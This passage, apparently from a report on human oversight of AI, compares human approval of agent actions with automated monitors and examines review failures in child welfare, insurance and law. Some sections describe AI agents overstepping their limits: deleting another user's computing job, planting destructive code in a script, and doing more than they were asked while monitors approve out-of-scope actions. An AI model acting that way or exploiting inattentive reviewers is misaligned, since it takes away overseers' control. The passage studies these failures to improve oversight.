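Staff also knew things about the current report that the score didn't properly reflect. In one case, the tool gave the maximum score of 20 to a family with a long history, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in investigating. In another, the score was low even though a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The caseworker wanted to investigate, partly because someone had made a similar report before. Staff recognised gaps in the records too. One caseworker, reviewing the case of a 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals, believed his dentist had never reported the neglect because the boy was white.

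Some staff deliberately adjusted for racial bias in who gets reported. Others said they ignored race altogether, and one supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". Staff could reduce a bias across thousands of cases without calculating a rate because its apparent cause was visible in each file. They could see from a long record of public service use that the score might be too high, whereas the reviewer in the shortlisting example has no such clue.

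The narrower gap is still weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. Tossing a coin for every report would have removed the gap entirely. The staff's gap was also nearly the same before the tool arrived, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that staff may largely have kept deciding as they always had. However, staff did show some sign of judging which scores to follow. A technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores for a time, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong ones.

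It is also unclear whether fairer decisions were more accurate. In the first analysis, the tool alone would have been right 4.5 percentage points more often than the staff. With the corrected data, the staff were right 2 points more often, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. Both analyses used later reports and foster care placements to measure accuracy, but many staff considered these poor measures of whether a child had been in danger. For example, a divorced couple who repeatedly report each other out of spite make a child look at risk.

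Human discretion can also widen a gap between groups. Cheng and colleagues cite Albright's research on judges who saw a risk score before deciding whether to require bail. The judges overrode the algorithm's recommendations in ways that left Black defendants worse off relative to white defendants than the algorithm alone would have.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) give the Allegheny tool more of the credit in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. They studied almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019 and found that introducing the tool cut the racial gap in investigations by about 3 percentage points, from about 11. The change was greatest for the highest scores, where the default is to investigate. Decisions also varied less between workers after the tool was introduced. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, so some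 caution is warranted, but they also cite a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills in which giving staff elsewhere a similar score reduced racial disparities.

They dismiss Cheng and colleagues' comparison as "purely theoretical" because nobody designed the tool to work without people. The objection is fair if the question is whether the county should have adopted the tool, but measuring what human review adds requires comparing the staff's decisions with the tool's. The two findings are compatible, because the tool may have made staff more consistent while staff corrected some of its bias.

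### What one output can reveal

A reviewer can recognise some biases in a single output, such as a slur or an explicit stereotype. For example, a draft might attribute an elderly patient's new confusion to age without suggesting any tests. A reviewer who has the record can also notice when a draft calls a patient's pain exaggerated without any support in the record. The Allegheny staff show that people can sometimes catch more than this if they know which kind of information misleads the system and can see it in the file.

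Reviewers need statistics to detect differences in how often, how quickly or how fully a system helps different groups. Suppose 5% of the hospital's drafts go to patients with limited English. The drafts offer an appointment to 24% of these patients and to 30% of everyone else, although both groups have similar needs. Telling one patient to rest and write again in a week may be good advice, so clinicians will approve the draft.

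To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the hospital needs about 420 drafts to patients with limited English, along with the much larger number to everyone else. A clinician who reviews 50 drafts a day sees only two or three to patients with limited English, so he or she would need about eight months to see 420 and would have to keep count throughout. The hospital sends 5,000 such drafts a year, so it could collect enough in about a month.

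Counting can reveal a gap, but whether the gap is unfair depends on which cases one compares. Before the Allegheny tool was introduced, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues put the gap at 6 points among reports with the same risk score, and at 9 to 10.5 points among children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment. The hospital would likewise have to decide which patients have similar needs, and clinicians would have to go back and read individual records to do so.

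## Does approving each step of an AI agent's work prevent harm?

The hospital's clinicians check a finished reply before it takes effect, but an AI agent takes many actions before it finishes, and any of them can do harm. The agent is a language model that works toward a goal in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and chooses the next action, until the task is done.

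Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a manual mode in which it asks the user for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user sees the proposed command and approves or refuses it. This user is a human in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, because the command won't run without their approval.

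Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of such harm, adapted from the company's incident log. In one, a user tells the agent to cancel a computing job. The agent finds the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it, though it may belong to someone else. A user who reads the approval prompt and knows the name of their own job can refuse.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

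Approval prompts often leave out information the user needs to judge whether an action is safe. Most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. If the agent wrote destructive code into that script ten steps earlier, the user won't see that code when approving the command.

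Approving each step also creates a great many prompts. Suppose the hospital replaced its drafting tool with an agent that took ten actions per message, such as booking an appointment or updating a medication list. Clinicians would face a million prompts a year. At five seconds each, answering them would take about 1,400 hours, more than the 830 hours the drafting tool could save. Reading everything an agent produces takes longer still. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that this reading would take even Anthropic's non-technical staff half their working week.

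People asked to approve each step of an agent's work eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Some stop looking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that a weakness in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to decide.

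Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%. The steps users take to avoid prompts are stronger evidence. By the summer of 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

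### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people stop a dangerous command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

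The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated monitor, a language model that compares each proposed action with what the user asked for. The monitor blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

Testers who saw the command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time. After 50 or more prompts, testers stopped it only about 5% of the time, while the monitor's rate stayed the same. Testers who click without reading probably reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, which may explain some of the decline. But the decline also fits the loss of attention over time that psychologists have found in other monitoring work.

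A catch rate means little without a false alarm rate. Ordinary users of Claude Code refuse 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, their ability to tell harmful commands from harmless ones (d′) was about 0.8, roughly that of an eyewitness identifying a face. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions from the ordinary work of Anthropic's staff, the monitor blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, so its high catch rate doesn't seem to come from blocking indiscriminately.

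### What the person adds to the monitor

A hospital or software company doesn't have to choose between the two checks, and it might expect a person and a monitor together to be much safer than the monitor alone. Anthropic reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the monitor allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
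|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either check could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the monitor alone would have stopped, and 76 points more than the person alone.

In general, the combined rate is

combined catch rate = m + (1 − m) × c

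where m is the monitor's catch rate and c is the share of the monitor's misses that the person catches. The person's overall catch rate doesn't appear in the formula. A reviewer who stopped 80% of dangerous commands would add nothing if the monitor had already stopped all of those.

Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the monitor missed, so c is 5.2%. They refused 14.6% of the commands that it blocked. If their catches had been unrelated to the monitor's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 misses instead of six, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 200 experiments. Testers and the monitor probably tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because those looked less dangerous on the screen. Even without this overlap, the combined rate would have been only 90.5%, because testers caught so few commands.

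The 89.6% is a calculation, since Anthropic didn't run the two checks together. People might examine a command less carefully if they know a monitor has already screened it, or more carefully if the monitor spares them the routine prompts.

An experiment with a different kind of agent gives some reason to doubt that fewer prompts are enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated personal assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed all 18 actions. For another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The first group blocked 59.6% of those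 seven actions. The second group blocked 53.9% and approved the rest, even though it had fewer actions to review.

How an organisation connects the two checks therefore matters as much as how good each one is. If Anthropic's monitor had only referred suspicious commands to the testers, and they had answered as they did in the study, the pair would have stopped only the 137 commands that both rejected. That is 13%, slightly fewer than the testers stopped alone. Claude Code falls between the two arrangements because, when the monitor blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach but may also ask the user for permission to go ahead.

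### How far to trust these figures

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, had a commercial reason to want this result. Agents that interrupt people less get more done, and the company reports that business customers using the automated monitor complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic announced the result together with its decision to make the monitor the default for most individual and team subscribers, and has since extended the default to other users.

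The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own files, because nothing they cared about could break. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, so it should have been easier to catch. The study is good evidence that people click through prompts, but the 13.6% figure may not hold in other settings.

In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve or refuse each action did more than four times as well. They refused only 6% of the actions that the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. The prompts described each action in plain language, and there were only 18 of them, so participants had little time to get bored. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had many to catch. Some of their misses may not have been mistakes. 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody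 had asked it to do but many travellers would welcome, while only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was away.

The monitor's 89% also depends on the task. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*) tested the monitors in Claude Code and two rival products. The requests often left the agent's limits unstated, such as whose files it could delete, and the monitors approved 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded those limits. When the requests stated the limits, the monitors approved 8% to 26%.

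A person could add the most by making up for this weakness of the monitors. A programmer may know that a folder belongs to a colleague, just as the clinician in the ibuprofen example knows about yesterday's phone call. Anthropic's experiment used obviously dangerous commands, so it gave testers little chance to use such knowledge. But a person can often supply it once, at the start, instead of at every prompt. When Yang and colleagues stated the limits and had the agents repeat the tasks, the agents proposed no out-of-bounds action in 384 runs.

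Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems (those that customers depend on) themselves. That advice is compatible with the study if people examine a single important change more carefully than they approve a fiftieth prompt, which is plausible but which the study didn't test. Careful reviewers sometimes succeed. During a 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a human reviewer refused an agent's harmful contribution to a public software project, although AISI's *Incident Report* warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

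### Harm and approval in real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the monitor in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions, and all came from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions under the monitor.

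These figures come from real work, unlike the experiment's, but they are weaker evidence about cause. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Manually approved sessions may therefore contain more harm because people choose that mode for riskier jobs. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged sessions under the monitor 2.6 times as often as manually approved ones, the difference would disappear across all sessions. The comparison does show that serious harm gets past manual approval in practice, but not how often, because most sessions are never flagged.

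Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole task, compared with 3% of individual commands. A plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before the work starts, when changing course is easy. This might seem to support having the hospital's clinicians approve an agent's plan and leave the steps to a monitor.

But a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design, so a rejection doesn't show that they caught a harmful plan. People can also follow an agent's lead on this kind of decision. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. Where more than one choice was reasonable, they chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time. The researchers had assigned the agent's preferences at random, so the quality of its choices alone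 can't explain this rate. However, none of the options was harmful, so the trial measured the agent's influence and not how often analysts miss errors.

A good plan also protects people only if the agent follows it. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying inside their permitted folders.

### Does overseeing agents wear down the skills it needs?

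A tester who stops reading after 50 prompts may recover after a break. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that working with agents also causes a slower and more lasting loss, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent well takes critical judgement, knowledge of the field and an understanding of what the agent is currently doing. People keep these abilities by doing the work that they hand over to the agent.

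The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about automated factories and aircraft. Companies automated the routine work and left a person to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that this arrangement undermines itself in several ways:

- Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who only watches gradually becomes an inexperienced one.
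- The operator has to step in when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.
- Good decisions depend on knowing the current state of the process. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, whereas someone who must suddenly take over has only minimal information.
- The company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether it is deciding correctly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

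Bainbridge also doubted the usual remedy of making operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approving an AI agent's step takes even less attention, since the reviewer only has to click a button.

Mackworth's finding about attention, which Bainbridge cited, applies less well to permission prompts, because the agent stops and waits for an answer. The point about knowing the current state of the process still applies fully. A programmer who has paid little attention for an hour and must now judge one command has to reconstruct or guess what the agent has been doing.

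Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that Bainbridge's factories did not have. Developers can use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. Tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. Training on their approvals could therefore produce more such summaries, which would make later reviewers even less careful.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no new measurements. The most direct evidence they cite is the Polish colonoscopy study, in which doctors working without AI found fewer growths after their clinics had introduced it than before. But those doctors had been using AI to examine patients, which is quite different from approving an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call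 this initial evidence, and the recordings don't measure whether anyone became worse at catching errors.

The evidence cited for agents comes mainly from developers' own accounts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use agents in their work. The developers described shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also found it hard to review code they had not written. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and Passi is an author of both papers, so this is not independent support. Interviews can show that people take shortcuts, but not how many harmful actions get through as a result.

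The feedback loop through training is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential". Bainbridge's claim about fading skills had some support from earlier studies, which had found that experienced operators adjusted a process smoothly while inexperienced ones overshot. Bainbridge inferred that operators who only monitor lose this skill mostly from what psychologists knew about practice and memory.

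One objection is that people will adapt to reviewing agents' actions, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference makes adaptation harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Nothing Mitchell and colleagues cite follows the same reviewers of agents for long enough to find out.

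If skills do fade, the experience of today's reviewers may hide the problem for a while. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Thirteen of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had at least seven years of programming experience, so they learned the work before agents could do it for them.

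## What happens when institutions rely on human review?

In an experiment, the researcher decides how long reviewers get for each case and what they can look up, but at work the employer decides, and it may prefer quick approval to careful review. Health insurance, the courts and child welfare each provide a documented example.

### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. The denial letter had the signature of a medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims. In 2023, ProPublica reported, based on internal records it examined with The Capitol Forum, that this director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

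Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for medical reasons. Cigna's process, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), uses software to compare the codes on a claim with a list of procedures and the diagnoses that justify each one. Cigna pays the claims that match and sends the rest to a medical director. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one recalled that 50 denials took ten seconds.

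Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of review, whereas five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. The doctors had formal authority to decide, but almost no time or information. They also received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared cases.

Proper review would have cost Cigna more than the denials saved. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

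Cigna says the story is riddled with errors. It says PxDx is simple sorting software with no AI, covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, and pays 94% of the claims automatically. According to Cigna, the check doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, and the patient's doctor can resubmit the claim with a different code. Cigna also says its medical directors do review the mismatched claims, but it gives no figure of its own for how long they spend.

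If Cigna is right about the software, the case is not evidence of how often AI errs. It is still relevant to human review, because the doctors' job was to check a machine's output before it took effect. The records don't show how many of the denials were wrong. A second Cigna doctor upheld one of them because the patient, Van Terheyden, had no earlier vitamin D deficiency in his records. An independent reviewer found that denial wrong and overturned it seven months after the test.

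Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If people with wrongful denials appeal at the same rate, at least 95% of those denials will stand unless someone resubmits the claim.

Patients sued Cigna, which argued that its doctors made the decisions because they approved or denied each claim. The judge rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

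That ruling doesn't establish what Cigna did, because at this stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. It also turned out that three of the six plaintiffs hadn't had their claims denied through PxDx. The case was still open in August 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the court had scheduled a trial for November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

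### Invented cases in court

A lawyer who files a brief has much better conditions for review. They can look up every source, delete any sentence, and usually spend more than a second checking it. When they sign a brief filed in a US federal court, they also certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The judge remarked that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The case became famous, but lawyers kept making the same mistake. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court decisions about material that AI invented, mostly citations. By 12 October 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026),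 a legal technology company.

Most of the cases behind this number involve people representing themselves, not lawyers. The number also can't be turned into a catch rate, because the database leaves out invented citations that a lawyer removed before filing and those that nobody noticed. The number of filings written with AI is also unknown, but it must be large. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work. The lawyers in the database may therefore be a small minority of those who use AI. Still, their cases show that a professional duty to check, backed by penalties, doesn't ensure that everyone checks.

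Penalties for AI errors in legal filings vary. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred another lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs because he had relied on fictitious citations in three filings.

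Courts have a second check that the hospital lacks. The opposing lawyer has every reason to look for mistakes in a brief, and the judge reads it too, while nobody who receives a reply from the hospital is paid to find its errors. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who cite invented cases still win because they were right on the merits. Even then, the invented cases waste the other side's time and the court's.

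### Wrong scores in child welfare

The third case is more encouraging. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong inputs to Allegheny County's screening tool, so child welfare staff unknowingly saw some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with those shown.

Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even for the highest scores, where a supervisor had to approve any decision not to investigate. Their decisions had changed when the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

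The result doesn't show that staff recognised the errors as errors. A caseworker who ignored the scores and judged each report on its facts would still agree more often with correct scores than with wrong ones, because correct scores also reflect those facts. The study therefore shows that staff kept some independent judgement, which protected families from the fault. It doesn't measure how often staff caught harmful decisions, because a wrong score can still lead to the right decision.

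The clearest difference between this case and the insurance denials is how much information the reviewers had. Allegheny's caseworkers knew what the caller had alleged and assessed the report before they ran the tool, so they had a basis for disagreeing with the score. According to the former employees, Cigna's doctors saw little more than the mismatch.

Forming a view first is probably not enough without that extra information. It did not help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment, who judged the same recording as the AI and so had no separate facts to give them confidence in their first answer.

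The lawyers' failure to catch invented citations is harder to explain, because they had time, authority and access to the information. But looking up each citation in a finished brief is an extra task, and it seems unnecessary until one turns out to be invented. Allegheny caseworkers, by contrast, form a view of the case as they listen to the allegations, which is already their job. Incentives differ too. Cigna's doctors received scorecards on their speed, and lawyers who skip the check finish sooner.

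Three cases are too few to show which of these differences matters most. The first two also became known because something had gone wrong, and insurers or lawyers who check properly seldom make the news.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the best-known legal rule on human oversight. Article 14 requires the developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

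- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

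Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. After the EU's changes that year, most global companies have until December 2027 to comply, according to *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026). The European Commission had proposed August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

All five requirements concern what an overseer is able to do, and none sets a minimum catch rate or time per case. A doctor with an override button and a training certificate could arguably have every ability on the list and still sign 50 denials in ten seconds, although a court might well decide that this was not effective oversight. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection, since flawed advice misled some of the physicians in Pakistan even after their course on AI.

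In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) similarly criticised the draft Act for demanding effective oversight but giving little guidance on how to achieve it. Laux accepts that a law covering so many industries may not be able to do much more. The European Parliament had proposed that people should not interfere with a system where doing so would increase the risks. The final text of Article 14 leaves out this useful qualification, even though reviewers sometimes turn good outputs into bad ones.

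Europe's older data protection law, the GDPR, may even encourage token review. It restricts significant decisions based *solely* on automated processing. Laux explains that a university that uses AI to recommend which students to admit may escape this rule if an employee makes the final decision. The rule therefore gives organisations a reason to add a person, whether or not that person does anything useful. European data protection authorities have responded that oversight must be meaningful, not "just a token gesture".

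The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person "does not inherently ensure better outcomes" and is unlikely on its own to prevent a system from harming people. The paper identifies several mistaken assumptions behind this kind of oversight.

When a case is beyond a system, it may not hand over control, either because it has no means of doing so or because it does not detect that the case is unusual. Reviewers may not feel free to disagree with a recommendation, because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct or feel unqualified to challenge it. Institutions may also wrongly assume that a decision stops being automated once a person signs it. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests that where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations,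 organisations should presume that the decisions are fully automated and design their oversight accordingly.

Some of its examples are stronger evidence than others. In Durham, England, police officers reportedly often followed the recommendations of a tool that predicted reoffending. But officers would also often follow a tool that was usually right, so this doesn't show that they overlooked its mistakes. The algorithm that the British exam regulator used in 2020 is a better example. It gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An outside advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used it, so its members could not have stopped the harm, whatever problems they noticed.

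### When a reviewer protects the system

If reviewers often fail, a rule that requires them might do more than waste their time. Ben Green argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies on human oversight. The argument has four steps:

1. A government agency wants to use an algorithm with serious flaws, such as bias or frequent errors.
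2. A policy allows it to do so as long as a person oversees the algorithm or makes the final decision.
3. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't correct such flaws.
4. The flaws therefore remain, but the policy has made the algorithm look safe enough to use.

Green concludes that the burden of proof should shift to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency should have to show that using one is appropriate at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public should then have a chance to review and reject the plan.

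The third step is well supported for many tasks, but the Allegheny staff are an exception. The fourth is harder to test, because nobody can observe which algorithms agencies would have rejected if they had been unable to promise human oversight. The Cigna case partly supports it, because a doctor's signature made a bulk denial look like an individual medical decision. Van Terheyden suspected otherwise because the letter's wording was vague.

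But the case also counts against Green. The patients could sue over PxDx because their plans promised a decision by a medical director, and because California requires a qualified professional to make such decisions. Without those requirements, a fully automated denial might have been legal. Requiring human review can therefore help people expose a bad system, provided that someone outside the organisation finds out how the review works, which in this case took leaked records and former employees.

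Madeleine Clare Elish worries more about what happens to the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. She compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that a moral crumple zone protects the system and the organisation behind it.

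One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but public accounts that focused on those mistakes gave less attention to the role of automation. It had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand, then disconnected when doing so was especially difficult.

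Elish's idea describes some reviewers better than others. A lawyer who files an invented case could have looked it up, so blaming the lawyer seems fair. The idea partly fits Cigna's medical directors. They signed the letters, and ProPublica published some of their names, but the company designed the process and the patients sued the company.

The hospital's clinicians could easily become a moral crumple zone. Suppose the hospital expects each of them to approve a draft every 30 seconds, and one approves a reply with a dangerous dose. The record will show that a named professional approved the message, but it may not show that checking the dose properly would have put the clinician an hour behind schedule. The hospital could then discipline the clinician without changing the schedule, and the next clinician would be just as likely to miss an error.

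### What a person provides besides catching errors

A defender of human review can accept all this evidence about missed errors and still want a person to decide, usually for the sake of accountability. Corrêa and colleagues point out that an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it or make it compensate a victim. It also doesn't fear a penalty as a person does. If a doctor confirms each diagnosis, someone can be held accountable for it.

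This is a reason to make someone answerable, but not necessarily the reviewer. A hospital can pay compensation whether or not a clinician approved the message. Deterrence also works only on people who could have acted differently. A penalty may persuade a lawyer to look up a citation, but it can't make a doctor examine a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. If the aim is to deter harm, the penalty should fall on whoever decides how much time the reviewer gets.

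Human review also allows people to appeal. Someone who receives a bad decision needs to be able to reach a person who can listen to their reasons and change it. That person doesn't have to approve every output in advance. Van Terheyden got his money because an outside doctor read his medical record after the denial. But appeals can't replace checks beforehand, because they help only people who know that something is wrong and have the energy to object. A patient who receives a wrong dose may not know about the error.

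Corrêa and colleagues also argue that people bring empathy to a decision. In their example, a teacher talks to a student who keeps failing exams. The teacher might discover that the student has an undiagnosed learning disability or a family to care for, and arrange extra time. A system that applied one standard to everybody would fail the student again. This is partly an argument about accuracy, since the teacher learns something that the exam results don't show.

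Protecting dignity is the purpose of human review that depends least on results. The argument is that a person who may lose their benefits or liberty is owed a decision by someone who can understand what that loss means, even if a machine would make slightly fewer mistakes. Corrêa and colleagues therefore regard human involvement as a political and moral choice that a society might make even if it could fully automate oversight.

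These purposes remain valid even if reviewers catch few errors, but a signature alone serves them badly. When a reviewer spends 1.2 seconds on a patient's claim, the patient has not had a hearing in any sense that matters for dignity. Laux adds that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. If that human can't oversee the system effectively, the extra trust is misplaced and may harm the people who trusted it.

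The purposes can also conflict with safety. In the earlier invented example, a very good model produced five harmful replies per 100,000 on its own and eight with a clinician. A hospital that kept the clinician for accountability or dignity would be accepting three more harmful replies per 100,000. Some patients might accept that in exchange for knowing that a clinician had read their message. The hospital could avoid most of the conflict by naming a clinician who answers for the service and whom patients can contact, but who doesn't edit every draft.

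### Planning for reviewers who fail

Laux wants to keep human oversight but design it on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. They may lack the competence to judge the system or have incentives to judge it badly. Both problems can affect overseers who influence a decision before it takes effect and those who audit decisions afterwards.

Laux draws a remedy from democratic theory and calls it institutionalised distrust. Citizens can reasonably trust a democratic government partly because its institutions are built on distrust of the people in power. Elections limit their time in office, and courts can overrule them. Laux proposes six principles for applying this idea to the oversight of AI: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

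At the hospital, justification might require managers to explain in writing why they expect clinicians to catch the model's errors. Under periodical mandates, permission to use the tool could expire each year unless renewed. A group that included patients could decide collectively whether to renew it. Limited competence could mean that the department saving money from the tool does not also judge whether it is safe. Patients could challenge a decision before an outside body, and the hospital could publish how long clinicians spend on each draft.

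Some of these measures would have made PxDx much harder to run unnoticed. An insurer that had to publish its average review time would have had to defend 1.2 seconds or change it. The measures would have helped less with the lawyers, who already worked under institutionalised distrust, with opponents, judges and penalties. This caught many of them, but only after they had filed.

Laux developed the principles mainly for public institutions and doesn't claim they would remove all risk. They also rest on an analogy with government, not on measurements of how many errors they prevent. Their main advantage is that they don't depend on one person staying alert, because they give other people the information and power to notice when that person is no longer alert.

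### When is checking cheaper than doing the work?

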